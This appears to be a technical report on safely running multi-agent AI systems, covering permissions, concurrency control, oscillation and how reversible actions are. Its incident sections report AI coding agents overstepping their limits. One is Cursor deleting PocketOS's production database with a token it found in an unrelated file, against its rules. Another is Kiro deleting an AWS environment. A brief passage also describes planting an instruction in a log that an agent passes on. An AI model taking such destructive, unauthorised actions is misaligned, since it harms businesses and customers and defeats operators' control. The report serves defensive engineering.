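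A checker that runs on the same model as the agent it checks may catch fewer mistakes, because it may misread the same log in the same way. As a hypothetical example, if the share of mistakes it catches falls from 80% to 30%, then 19% of incidents end with an undetected mistake instead of 5.4%. A company can test for this problem with the method of *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images. The company collects answers known to be wrong, hides which model wrote each one, and compares how often a checker accepts its own model's mistakes and those of other models. This comparison shows whether the checker favours its own model or is lenient with all models.

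Sebin and colleagues recommend requiring evidence from outside the model, such as a cleared alert or a healthy measurement, before an agent can finish a task. For example, if guests cannot book, a test booking will fail whichever model the agent uses.

### Whose permissions an agent uses

A credential is a secret, such as a password or token, that proves to a system who is making a request. The easiest way to give an agent access is to let it use the credentials of the engineer who started it. The agent can then do everything the engineer can, and the system's records may not show which of them made a change. *CAPMAS* (2026), a proposed permission system for groups of agents, treats this as a basic mistake because the model's errors could then affect anything the user can reach.

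Dividing the work does not solve the problem if one agent can get another to act for it. Suppose the diagnosis agent on the hotel cluster can only read, but asks the repair agent to delete the booking database's storage. If the repair agent assumes the request is authorised and carries it out, the limit on the diagnosis agent does not protect the database. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a variant in which an agent without permission starts a new agent that has it. An outsider could exploit the same weakness, for example by planting an instruction in a log that the diagnosis agent reads and passes on.

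In *CAPMAS*, a delegated action may use only the permissions that every agent in the chain has. For *n* agents with permissions *P*₁ to *P*ₙ, these are *P*₁ ∩ *P*₂ ∩ … ∩ *P*ₙ. A request from a read-only diagnosis agent therefore stays read-only when it reaches the repair agent, and any attempted deletion fails.

The rule also blocks a legitimate repair if the diagnosis agent orders it. The order has to come from a person or program permitted to make the change, such as the engineer on duty or the orchestrator. But an orchestrator that holds every permission its specialists might need becomes the most dangerous agent in the group. It is safer if an engineer or a program with fixed rules grants the permission for each repair.

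*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends that permissions shrink at each step, with each agent passing on only what the subtask needs. According to *Bounded Agents* (2026), common login standards can record that a user authorised an orchestrator, which authorised a specialist, but they do not automatically reduce the permissions along the way. Macaroons are tokens that let their holder add restrictions but never remove any. A system still has to choose restrictions that suit the task. *CAPMAS* works them out from the user's written request, a step that could go wrong.

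*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) also recommends giving each agent its own identity, separate from those of the user and the agent that started it. A company can then see which agent made a change and withdraw that agent's access without locking out an engineer. Du and colleagues describe a simpler form of separation in a system that analyses X-ray data. A program sends each request to one of five specialists, each of which is given only some of the system's 60 tools. The specialist that controls motors has no tool that could overwrite files, so no instruction can make it overwrite them.

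On the hotel cluster, the repair agent could receive permission to read every deployment and to change `profile` and `reservation` for the next 30 minutes. Kubernetes' ordinary access rules can restrict an account to particular deployments, but not to changing only their images. For that, the company needs another check, for instance in an execution gateway, a separate program that every change must pass through.

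An intermediary program can keep the credentials. In the designs that *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) surveys, the intermediary checks that the agent has permission for the request and then performs the operation itself, so the agent never has a token that it could reuse for something else.

An agent's access also has to end when its task does. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that if someone stops a supervising agent, the agents it started may keep running. It adds that withdrawing a permission has to interrupt work in progress, which does not happen if the system checks permissions only at the start of a task. A time limit on access helps with both problems, because a forgotten agent eventually loses its permissions.

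### The PocketOS deletion

Two incidents from live systems show what can happen when a person delegates a task to an agent whose access goes well beyond what the task requires. The published accounts describe a single agent in each case, and neither incident is known to involve a failure between agents.

PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car-rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how an agent deleted the company's production database. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April 2026, which fits Crane's account that it happened on a Friday afternoon.

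The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in a test environment, it found that some credentials did not match and decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at the company's cloud provider, Railway. It searched for a token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete storage. The agent made one request, and Railway deleted the production database in nine seconds without asking for confirmation.

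The backups disappeared too, because Railway stored them in the same volume. The most recent copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

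Railway later recovered the database and PocketOS got all its data back, according to Railway's account in Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. Railway keeps separate copies at another site in case of disasters, and Abdelwahab attributes the apparent loss of the backups to the way the deletion affected Railway's own records. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to change their minds, but deletions requested by programs took effect at once. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both.

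Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit a token. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, including some limited to a single project or environment, but admits that the website did not make the choice obvious. As he describes them, though, these tokens limit where someone can act but not what they can do there. A token for the production environment might therefore still have allowed the deletion, even if Crane needed it only for domains.

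When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had broken its instructions and had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment. The model produced this explanation after the deletion, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted. Crane's project rules and Cursor's own rules prohibited destructive actions that the user had not requested, but they did not restrict the agent's access, and it could still use any token it could read. If the token had been held by an intermediary instead of stored in a file, the agent would not have found it.

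### The Kiro outage at AWS

The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro, Amazon's AI programming tool, had caused a 13-hour interruption at AWS the previous December. According to four people familiar with the matter, engineers let Kiro change a system that customers use to examine their costs, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees told the newspaper that AWS treated such tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers would normally have needed a second person's approval, but in this case they did not. Several employees said another Amazon AI tool had been involved in an earlier outage.

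Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same result. The interruption affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of the company's 39 regions, and Amazon said it received no customer inquiries about it. The company had told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

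Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". In an earlier, narrower statement to the newspaper, it had said that both incidents were user error and that the second did not affect a "customer facing AWS service".

The two accounts of the December incident differ mainly over what to blame. Amazon does not deny that Kiro chose to delete the environment, and the newspaper's report also describes permissions that were too broad. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have done the same damage. But normal practice at AWS required a second person to approve such a change, and the engineer's permissions did not enforce this, so Kiro could use them to delete the environment without that approval. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production.

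Amazon's retail business, which is separate from AWS, faced similar questions in March. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reported that a briefing note for engineers described a "trend of incidents" and listed changes made with the help of generative AI among the factors. Amazon called the review "part of normal business", according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*.

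## Preventing agents from making conflicting changes

Two agents can spoil each other's work even when each has a clear task and suitable permissions. Lyu and colleagues recorded one such case on the live Kubernetes cluster with the faulty rollout.

### The canary case

One agent had the repair task from the first section. It had to find every deployment running the wrong image and restore the right one. A second agent was preparing a canary release of `geo`. It had to check which image `geo` was running and create a new deployment, `geo-canary`, with the same image. The new deployment would have no running copies until the next release, when it would take a small share of the traffic.

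| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The repair agent lists the deployments and finds wrong images on `geo`, `profile` and `reservation`. |
| 4.5 s | The canary agent reads the image of `geo`, which is still the bad one. |
| 6.1 s | The canary agent creates `geo-canary` with the bad image. |
| 8.2 s | The repair agent sets the right image on its three deployments. |

Both agents reported success. The cluster now had a canary configured to use the bad image. The canary had no running copies, so no alarm would go off until the release sent customer traffic to it.

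Lyu and colleagues argue that a stronger model would have done the same, because every step was correct when the agent took it. That goes a little too far, because the repair agent's closing check listed `geo-canary` and the agent decided it was outside the incident. The completion test in the previous section, that no deployment is on the bad image, would have caught it, but only because the canary already existed by then. If the canary agent had read the image at 4.5 seconds and created the deployment a minute later, the closing check would have found nothing wrong.

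The canary agent acted on a stale read, a value that was correct when the agent read it but has since changed. The repair agent also had a stale read, because its list of deployments went out of date when the canary appeared. In a write conflict, by contrast, two agents change the same thing. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which argues that designers of multi-agent systems should make such conflicts a priority, gives the example of two agents that open the same file. One speeds up a function and the other fixes a bug elsewhere in the file. Each saves its own version, and the second save silently erases the first agent's work.

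The usual standard for avoiding both problems is serializability. A run is serializable if running the agents one at a time, in some order, would have given the same reads and the same final state. If the repair agent had gone first, the canary agent would have copied the right image. In the other order, the repair agent would have found four wrong images instead of three. The canary ends up on the right image in both orders, so the actual result matches neither.

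Database theory tests for this by drawing an arrow from one agent to another whenever the first must have come earlier. The canary agent read the image of `geo` before the repair agent changed it, so one arrow runs from the canary agent to the repair agent. But the repair agent listed the deployments before the canary existed, so another arrow runs from the repair agent to the canary agent. The two arrows form a loop, so no order can satisfy both. A run without any loop is always serializable.

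Serializability says nothing about whether the agents did the right thing. If two agents take turns making bad repairs, the run is perfectly serializable.

### Taking turns, dividing the objects and merging copies

The simplest remedy is to run one agent at a time and have the second reread everything after the first finishes. In the canary case this took 50.2 seconds, compared with 31.8 seconds for the uncoordinated run. A delay of about 18 seconds is small for a correct repair, but it grows with the length of the tasks, and some agents work for hours.

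A company can also give each agent its own objects to change, but this does not prevent every conflict. In the canary case, the repair agent changed only existing deployments and the canary agent created only a new one. They never wrote to the same object, and the fault came from what they read. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) describes the same problem in programming. Two agents read a shared description of the database, then one writes a migration script and the other writes tests, each in its own file. Another agent then changes the database system named in the description, which leaves both files written for the wrong one.

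Dividing the objects among agents prevents them from erasing each other's work, so it is still worth doing where possible. But it requires knowing in advance what each agent will change, and the repair agent's job was to find out what to change.

Programmers usually prevent conflicting changes by working in separate copies of a project. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) describes CAID, a system that gives each coding agent its own copy and merges the results. A manager agent maps which parts of the project depend on which, and a task can start only when everything it depends on is finished. Yang and colleagues found that CAID succeeded on 63.3% of tasks with separate copies and 55.5% when the agents shared one workspace. A single agent succeeded on 57.2%, slightly more than the agents sharing a workspace.

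An ordinary merge detects a conflict only when two agents have edited the same lines. If one agent renames a function and another writes new code that uses the old name, the merge succeeds but the program breaks. Running tests after the merge can catch this. A bigger limitation for operations is that nobody can copy a production cluster, let two agents change the copies, and merge the results back into the live system. Separate copies therefore suit code and configuration files that go live later, but not repairs to running services.

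### Locks and restarts

Databases have handled simultaneous changes for decades, mostly with two methods. In two-phase locking (2PL), a program takes a shared lock on anything it reads and an exclusive lock on anything it changes, and keeps its locks until it finishes. Other programs can read an item under a shared lock but cannot change it. In optimistic concurrency control (OCC), programs run without locks while the system records what each one reads. When a program finishes, the system checks whether another program has changed those items since they were read. If so, the program discards its work and starts again.

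Both methods work best when the work is short. A database transaction usually takes milliseconds, but an agent can spend minutes generating text between reading something and acting on it. Locks make everyone else wait during that time, and a conflict under OCC means the agent has to redo the work. Yang and colleagues conclude that neither method is better in general, because the choice depends on how often agents conflict and on whether waiting or repeating work is worse.

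Lyu and colleagues replayed the canary case under each method. The steps in these runs came later than in the timeline above. With 2PL, both agents began by reading widely, so both held many shared locks. The canary agent could not add a deployment to the list that the repair agent had locked, and the repair agent could not change `geo` because the canary agent had locked it. Each agent was waiting for the other, which is called a deadlock. After about 16 seconds the software cancelled the canary agent, which then waited for the repair to finish and redid all its work. The run took 53.1 seconds, longer than taking turns.

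OCC took 63.7 seconds. The canary agent had surveyed the whole cluster at the start, so all three repairs changed something it had read. The agent discarded about 32 seconds of work, although only one field of the new deployment was wrong.

Another difficulty with OCC is that it normally keeps a program's changes in a private buffer until the final check. On a live cluster, a change takes effect at once, and an agent often has to see the effect before choosing its next step. Locks have a similar problem, because cancelling an agent to break a deadlock means undoing changes that are already live.

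Locking each tool call separately avoids the long waits but does not prevent conflicting changes. In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) tested agents that tried to cancel the same shop order or change its address. With nothing to coordinate them, four agents produced three contradictory results per run and eight agents produced seven. Locks on single calls gave the same numbers, because an agent releases its lock after reading the order and takes a new one to write, and the order can change while the agent decides what to do. A lock held for the whole task prevented every contradiction but made the other agents wait.

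OCC did much better in this test than in the canary case. It also prevented every contradiction, by rejecting three outdated changes per run with four agents. In a harder test with injected faults, 82% of runs under OCC ended cleanly, compared with 84% under Atomix, the researchers' own system, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OCC probably did better here than in the canary case because the tasks were short. The agents made one model call between reading and writing, which took about 0.7 seconds, so a rejected change wasted little work. OCC is a reasonable choice for short tasks but a poor one for an agent that investigates for half an hour before making a change.

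### How MTPO works

Lyu and colleagues' own method, Monotonic Trajectory Pre-Order (MTPO), relies on an agent's ability to read about a change and correct its work accordingly, which a database program cannot do. An agent that reads that `geo` has a new image can work out which of its steps depended on the old one and redo only those.

When the agents start, the software gives each one a rank. The final result has to match what the agents would have produced by running one at a time in that order. All tool calls go through the software, which applies different rules to reads and writes.

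The software filters what each agent reads. An agent sees its own changes and those of agents ranked before it, but not those of agents ranked after it. Suppose the repair agent ranks first. When it lists the deployments at the end, the software leaves out `geo-canary`, because the canary does not exist yet in that order. To do this, the software keeps earlier copies of the data or earlier results of the same command. If it can do neither, it temporarily undoes the changes made by agents ranked after the reader and notifies those agents.

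Writes take effect immediately, so they can happen in the wrong order. Suppose the second-ranked agent has already set the image of `geo` when the first-ranked agent sets it too. The second agent's change would have replaced the first one anyway, so the software records the late change but doesn't change the live image. When a change depends on the previous value, such as adding an entry to a list, the software instead undoes the second agent's change, applies the first agent's, and then reapplies the second's. Every tool therefore needs an undo step defined before it runs. An irreversible change, such as a payment, has to wait until all lower-ranked agents have finished.

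When a lower-ranked agent changes something that a higher-ranked agent has already read, the software also notifies the higher-ranked agent. Notifications never go the other way, because the agents could then keep reacting to each other's changes forever. Suppose that *x* and *y* are both 8, and that one agent has to set *x* to half of *y* while the other has to set *y* to half of *x*. Both read 8 and write 4. If each is then notified of the other's change, both write 2, then 1, and they never stop. With one-way notifications, the lower-ranked agent sets *x* to 4 and is finished. The higher-ranked agent learns that *x* is now 4, sets *y* to 2 and stops. The result is the same as if the lower-ranked agent had finished before the other started.

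In the canary case, the repair agent changed `geo` 15.7 seconds into the run, and the software notified the canary agent. The canary agent reread the image, saw that only the image of `geo-canary` was affected, and corrected it with one command, finishing 6.4 seconds after the change to `geo`. The run took 32.8 seconds, one second longer than the uncoordinated run that left the canary on the bad image.

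Lyu and colleagues prove that MTPO is serializable if three assumptions hold:

- Each agent would succeed at its task if it ran alone, whatever the order.
- Every action goes through a registered tool that declares correctly what it reads and changes, and agents deal with each notification before they act again.
- An agent that receives a notification judges correctly whether it matters and repairs exactly the steps that depended on the old value.

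The second assumption is hard to meet in production. If an engineer types a command directly or an ordinary script changes the cluster, the change bypasses the software and the agents receive no notification. The proof also covers only the state after all agents have finished and dealt with their notifications. Before that point, `geo-canary` ran on the bad image's record for several seconds. This was harmless because `geo-canary` had no running copies, but a service taking bookings would have served real customers during that time.

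### The ten-workload test

Lyu and colleagues then compared MTPO with the other methods on ten pairs of tasks. Five came from AIOpsLab and five from WorkBench, a simulated office with email, calendars and customer records. The original tasks never interfere with each other, so the researchers wrote a conflicting second task for each one by hand. Each method had ten trials on each pair, using the inexpensive model DeepSeek V4 Flash. A trial counted as correct if the final state matched the result of running the two tasks one after the other, in either order.

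| Method | Correct trials | Speed compared with taking turns | Tokens compared with taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | The reference for the others | 1.0× | 1.0× |
| No coordination | 13% | About 1.5× | About the same |
| Locks (2PL) | Far more than without coordination | 1.04× | Substantially more |
| Restarts (OCC) | Far more than without coordination | 0.93× | 1.83× |
| MTPO | About 5% below taking turns | 1.4× | 1.15× |

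Companies pay for tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Neither locks nor optimistic concurrency control (OCC) saved much time, because locks caused 0.81 deadlocks per trial and OCC caused 0.95 restarts per trial.

MTPO's remaining errors occurred when the third assumption failed. In five of the 100 trials, the agent received the notification and wrongly decided it did not matter. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to make this mistake less often, but they did not test one. After the mistake, the agent reports success and the wrong state remains, as in the original canary case.

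The researchers chose pairs that would conflict, so the 13% does not mean that uncoordinated agents usually fail. The test used only two agents at a time, and no one has measured how often agents conflict in ordinary operations.

Taking turns is usually better for repairs to production. MTPO cuts the time by a little under a third but leaves an undetected mistake in a few percent of contested cases. Read-only agents can still search in parallel, but their findings may be out of date by the time of the repair, so the agent making the change should first reread the current state.

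### How far the case for concurrency control goes

Yang and colleagues make the broader claim that many failures blamed on poor communication between agents are really stale reads and lost changes. They support it with other researchers' figures, some of which do not fit well. For example, they attribute all the failures that MAST classifies as misalignment between agents to stale reads and inconsistent state. But the most common types in that category are agents acting against their own reasoning and drifting off the task, which can happen when nobody else has changed anything.

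They argue more convincingly that better models will not make such controls unnecessary. More agents mean more conflicts however good the model is, and an engineer cannot inspect or debug a rule that exists only in a model's training. They also warn that methods that make agents reason about conflicts require much more of the model than controls that work without its involvement. MTPO combines the two approaches. Its software enforces the order of writes, but the model decides what to do about a stale read.

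S-Bus, a program that sits between the agents and their shared data, relies less on the model. It logs every item that each agent requests. When an agent tries to save its work, S-Bus rejects the change if any item in that agent's log has changed since the agent requested it. In a test on planning data systems, 590 of 639 saved changes were based on inconsistent versions of the data without this check, compared with none of 638 with it.

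However, the log captured only 26.1% of the items the agents used at any single step, because an agent can rely on something already in its working text without requesting it again. Keeping the log for a whole session raises the figure, but Khan estimates it still covers less than 70% of the items that influenced an agent.

Preventing conflicts did not make the agents' work better, either. When each agent had its own item to write, a model acting as judge rated the results coherent in every trial, whether or not the agents had read outdated data. When all the agents wrote to one shared item, the results contradicted themselves in 100% of trials with S-Bus and 85.6% without it. S-Bus had preserved every agent's contribution, including conflicting ones. Khan therefore recommends S-Bus only when each agent has its own item to write.

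Atomix, like MTPO, depends on correct declarations. Before it makes a change final, it waits until no earlier work on the same items can still arrive, so an engineer has to declare which items each tool affects. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately made these declarations too narrow, 66 conflicts got through in 200 trials.

Conditions outside the database can also change while an agent is thinking. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that checks a supplier's certificate and a manager's approval before placing an order. If the manager withdraws the approval while the agent is still working, the database will accept the order anyway, because the approval is stored elsewhere. On the hotel cluster, a new card charge might begin after the payments engineer confirms that none are in progress but before the agent restarts `reservation`. He and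 Yu propose checking everything the decision relied on and keeping it from changing until the write is permanent. Their prototype stopped every conflict they staged and added about 3 milliseconds per change, but it can protect only the facts its designers thought to include.

### The DynamoDB outage

An automated program caused one of the largest cloud outages of 2025 by running a check too early. The programs involved were ordinary automation and did not use a language model. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the outage, which affected DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on, in the Northern Virginia region.

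Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the system that translates a service's name into the addresses of machines. A program called the DNS Planner regularly writes a new plan listing the machines to use. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, work independently to apply the latest plan, so the work continues if one fails. Before an Enactor starts applying a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the one in use.

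On the night of 19 October, the following happened:

1. One Enactor checked its plan, began to apply it and ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The second Enactor started a clean-up that deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. At the same time, the delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check was out of date by then.
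5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and this removed every address for the service.

The deletion also prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. The failure began at 11:48 pm Pacific time. The engineers found the cause 50 minutes later and restored the addresses at 2:25 am. Other services that depended on DynamoDB had problems until the following afternoon.

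The Enactors made each update to an address in a single transaction, so two Enactors could not leave a mixture of two plans. But they checked the plan's age outside that transaction, a mistake similar to that of the agents in the Atomix test that locked each call separately. A program can avoid this mistake by comparing the versions in the same step as the write. MTPO's rule for late writes would also have helped, since it records an older value that arrives after a newer one but does not put it into effect.

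AWS switched off both programs worldwide and said it would fix the race condition and add protection against incorrect plans before using them again. A company that runs several repair agents for reliability should expect the same kind of race condition, and an agent that takes minutes to choose an action leaves much more time for one to occur.

### Agents that keep reversing each other

Two agents can also keep undoing each other's changes indefinitely. Suppose one agent on the hotel cluster adds copies of `reservation` whenever guests wait too long, and another removes copies that look idle. Removing them makes guests wait, so the first agent adds them back. Serializability does not prevent this, because the agents may already take turns and read the current state every time.

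The AWS outage included a reversal of this kind within a single automated system. Health checks ran on new machines before their network settings had arrived, so healthy machines failed. The system took them out of service, then put them back when the next check succeeded. This constant switching overloaded the checking system, which then removed more capacity. The connection errors stopped after engineers turned off the automatic removal. AWS has since planned to limit how much capacity one load balancer (the component that spreads requests over machines) can remove in this way.

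Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *Taming the Agentic RAN*, studied two agents that followed simple rules, without a language model, on a 5G test network with simulated radio. One agent gave a service that needs quick responses a larger share of the network's capacity whenever the service's delays were too long. The other cut the total capacity to save energy whenever some of it looked unused. The extra share looked unused, so the second agent cut the total. Delays then rose, and the first agent asked for more.

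Delay makes this worse. An agent that acts every *T* seconds but sees the effects only after *τ* seconds keeps adjusting in the same direction until the results arrive. With steps of size *δ*, it overshoots by at least *δ* × ⌈*τ*/*T*⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. In the test, the agents moved 2 units of capacity every 5 seconds and the delay was about 7 seconds, so the formula gives a minimum overshoot of 4 units, out of a total of 51.

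The researchers then added a program that had to approve every change. It refused changes that would commit more than the total capacity, changes to a setting altered in the last 8 seconds, and changes too small to matter. The 8-second wait is slightly longer than the delay, so an agent always sees the result of the last change to a setting before it can change that setting.

| Set-up | Swing in total capacity (units) | Time the first service was too slow to respond | Time the second service fell below its speed target |
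|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed settings, no agents | 0 | 82.8% | 0.6% |
| First agent only | 0 | 81.7% | 55.0% |
| Both agents | 8.4 | 84.5% | 40.2% |
| Both agents with the added program | 0.4 | 92.9% | 0.3% |

The added program nearly eliminated the swings and protected the second service. But the fixed settings did about as well for the second service and better for the first, so the test gives no reason to run these two agents. The first service was slow in every set-up because the simulated radio caused long delays. The evidence that the oscillation would continue endlessly is also weak. When the researchers repeated the rise in traffic, the total moved again in only three of five runs, by 2, 2 and 6 units, and most of these changes were smaller than the formula predicts.

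The test also provides little evidence about waiting periods, because the waiting rule caused only 11 of the program's 548 refusals. The capacity rule caused the other 537. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang had also set the minimum size of a change below the agents' usual step, so the minimum-size rule never applied.

A related remedy is to make reversals harder than other changes. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) proposes a design for systems of independent agents in which an agent may reverse the previous decision only if this improves the result by at least a set threshold. The agent that saves money on the hotel cluster might have to show a saving of 20% before it removes copies that another agent has just added. Raising the threshold reduces this switching back and forth but keeps the cluster in a poor state for longer. The proposal comes with a mathematical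 argument but no measurements.

A company can also give each resource a single owner, so that other agents can ask for changes but not make them. *ARBITER* (Habibi and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes a repair system for Kubernetes in which one ordinary program makes every change and models only propose them. STRATUS also lets only one agent write at a time. ARBITER's program limits how many repairs can run at once. It also ignores a proposal if the same kind of change to the same target is already under way, which stops two agents from making the same repair twice. But the program could still accept a proposal to add copies and, once that is complete, another to remove them. Habibi and Leon-Garcia list avoiding oscillation among their requirements, but they did not measure it in their experiments. To prevent it, the owner would also need a waiting period or a rule about which goal comes first.

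If these measures fail, software can detect a conflict by counting how many times in a row it has to restore the same settings. *A Conflict-Aware Resource Management Framework for the Computing Continuum* (Popescu-Vifor, Murturi and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that regularly checks whether each agent's settings are still in place on a Kubernetes cluster and restores them if not. After several restorations in a row, it marks the agent as conflicting. The agents in this system are stored settings, not language models, but the method would work for either because the program only has to detect that a setting keeps changing back. No such conflict arose in the paper's one experiment, so the method has not yet caught a real one. On the hotel cluster, the software could respond to a third reversal within ten minutes by keeping the larger number of copies of `reservation`, blocking both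 agents from changing it, and calling an engineer to decide whether speed or cost matters more.

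## Working out beforehand which actions can be undone

An agent that has suitable permissions and conflicts with no other agent can still make a change that the company cannot reverse. After PocketOS lost its database, it believed for more than a day that it could not recover it. A company should check whether it can undo a change before the agent makes it, because most ways of undoing a change depend on a copy of the old state.

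### Three requirements for exact restoration

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose a scheme for sorting agents' actions by how well someone can undo them. In their scheme, exact restoration has three requirements:

- A complete record of the earlier state exists, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
- The agent can already write that state back without another person's help.
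- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An action can meet one requirement for being undone and fail the others. A log may record an old access rule in full, but an agent can't restore the rule without permission to edit access rules. A company can delete a public post and return the page to its earlier state, but people may already have read the post.

The third requirement is the hardest to meet in production. An agent that sets the wrong image on `geo-canary` can restore the old one before any guest notices. On `reservation`, restoring the image would not correct the bookings guests had made in the meantime. Waghmare and Sufi are more lenient when outsiders notice a change only incidentally, for example through an automatic notification, and judge it by whether the state itself can be recovered. They admit that the line between incidental notice and deliberate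 disclosure needs clearer guidance.

### The five classes and how to assign them

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing changes | Act |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the old state, with all three requirements met | Act, then notify a person |
| R2, compensable | A known further action that leads to an acceptable equivalent, at a limited cost known in advance | Ask, or stay within a budget approved beforehand |
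| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort; this class includes changes to access, credentials, availability and physical equipment | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act alone, though a person can authorise the action |

An engineer can apply these definitions to a tool in the following order before any agent may use it:

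1. List everything that a successful call would change, including any automation it triggers and any message it causes someone to receive.
2. If it changes nothing, choose R0. Otherwise, rate each change separately.
3. If the change gives information to outsiders or destroys something that nobody can rebuild, choose R4.
4. If it affects access, credentials or availability, or if recovery would need a person's help or an unpredictable amount of work, choose R3.
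5. If it meets all three requirements for exact restoration, choose R1. If it does not, but a known action would make up for it at a predictable cost, choose R2.
6. Give the call the highest class of any of its changes. If anything remains unclear, choose R4.

One tool can often do both harmless and dangerous things. Waghmare and Sufi therefore classify each tool by the worst it can do and add rules that lower the class for particular arguments. A call that matches no rule keeps the tool's original class. A rule should describe the safe form of a call precisely instead of looking for dangerous words. For example, a database query that begins with `SELECT`, the command for reading, can still call a function that changes data.

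A company can also lower an action's class by saving the old state first. The company must declare what the software will save, how to restore it and how long to keep it. If the software cannot confirm the copy before the call, the action keeps its higher class. Saving a file does not lower the class of a payment or disclosure that the same call causes.

The classifier checks only that the copy exists, so the company still has to test restoring it. Waghmare and Sufi rated saving a commit in Git, the usual version-control program, as R1, because Git has a documented way to undo it. When they tried this during a merge, the files came back but Git lost its record that a merge was under way.

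The engineer should also note whether the call is safe to repeat and whether the agent can check that it took effect. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a change succeeds but the confirmation is lost. Two small open models carried out tasks such as renewing a subscription, and the researchers removed the confirmation in every trial with a fault. When the software simply repeated the call, it duplicated the effect in 53% of 960 trials. In two payment tasks, duplicates fell from 60% and 35% of trials to zero when the software attached a key that let the server recognise a repeated request, but keys made no difference where the server ignored them.

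### Eight operations on the hotel site

The table below applies the class definitions to eight common operations. The ratings are this report's own, not taken from Waghmare and Sufi's registry of tools, and nobody has tested them.

| Operation | Class | What to save first | What stays irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the deployments | R0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Scale `reservation` from three copies to five | R1 | The old number of copies | The cost of running the extra copies |
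| Apply a new manifest, the file that describes a resource, to a deployment | R1 if the deployment has no traffic, otherwise R2 or higher | The old manifest | Whatever the new version did to guests or data while it ran |
| Charge a guest's card | R2 if the agent can refund the full amount | The payment's reference number | Fees, and any trouble the guest had without the money |
| Rotate a secret, such as a database password | R3 | The old secret and a list of the services that use it | Requests that failed because a service still had the old secret |
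| Change the site's DNS record | R3 | The old record | Bookings lost while visitors' computers remembered the wrong address |
| Drop the bookings table | R4 without a tested copy, R3 with one | The table's structure and rows, stored where the command cannot reach them | Bookings made after the copy, and bookings that failed before the restoration |
| Email every guest | R4 | Nothing helps | What guests have read and done as a result |

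Small differences in a command can change its class. Scaling `reservation` down to zero copies takes bookings offline, so it belongs in R3, even though the same command can add copies. A manifest that changes access rules would also belong in R3.

Restoring an earlier state is sometimes the wrong repair. If a company changed a password because someone had stolen it, restoring the old one would let the thief back in. The company should issue a third password instead.

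The last column also helps a person who has to approve a rollback. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a system for agents that operate ordinary applications. Before a rollback, it shows the user which steps it can restore and marks the effects it cannot reverse automatically.

### Two other schemes

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) classifies actions as idempotent, reversible, compensable or irreversible. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) instead scores each action from 0 to 1. The three schemes correspond roughly as follows, where *w* is a weight for the rule writer's confidence that the undo works.

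| Waghmare and Sufi | Zhai and colleagues | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Idempotent | No score, because reads skip the check |
| R1 | Reversible | *w*, or 0 if a condition for the undo does not hold |
| R2 | Compensable | *w* × (1 − loss) |
| R3 | No equivalent | No equivalent |
| R4 | Irreversible | 0 |

Zhai and colleagues use "idempotent" for actions that change nothing. Engineers normally use it for an action that has no further effect when repeated, such as setting an image to `hotel:40`. An operator who lets agents take every idempotent action in the normal sense would therefore also let them change images.

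The schemes disagree about email. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi put it in R4, a stricter class. A correction may be enough if the first message gave the wrong check-in time, but it does little if the message contained another guest's card details. R4 is therefore the safer class for a tool that can send either message.

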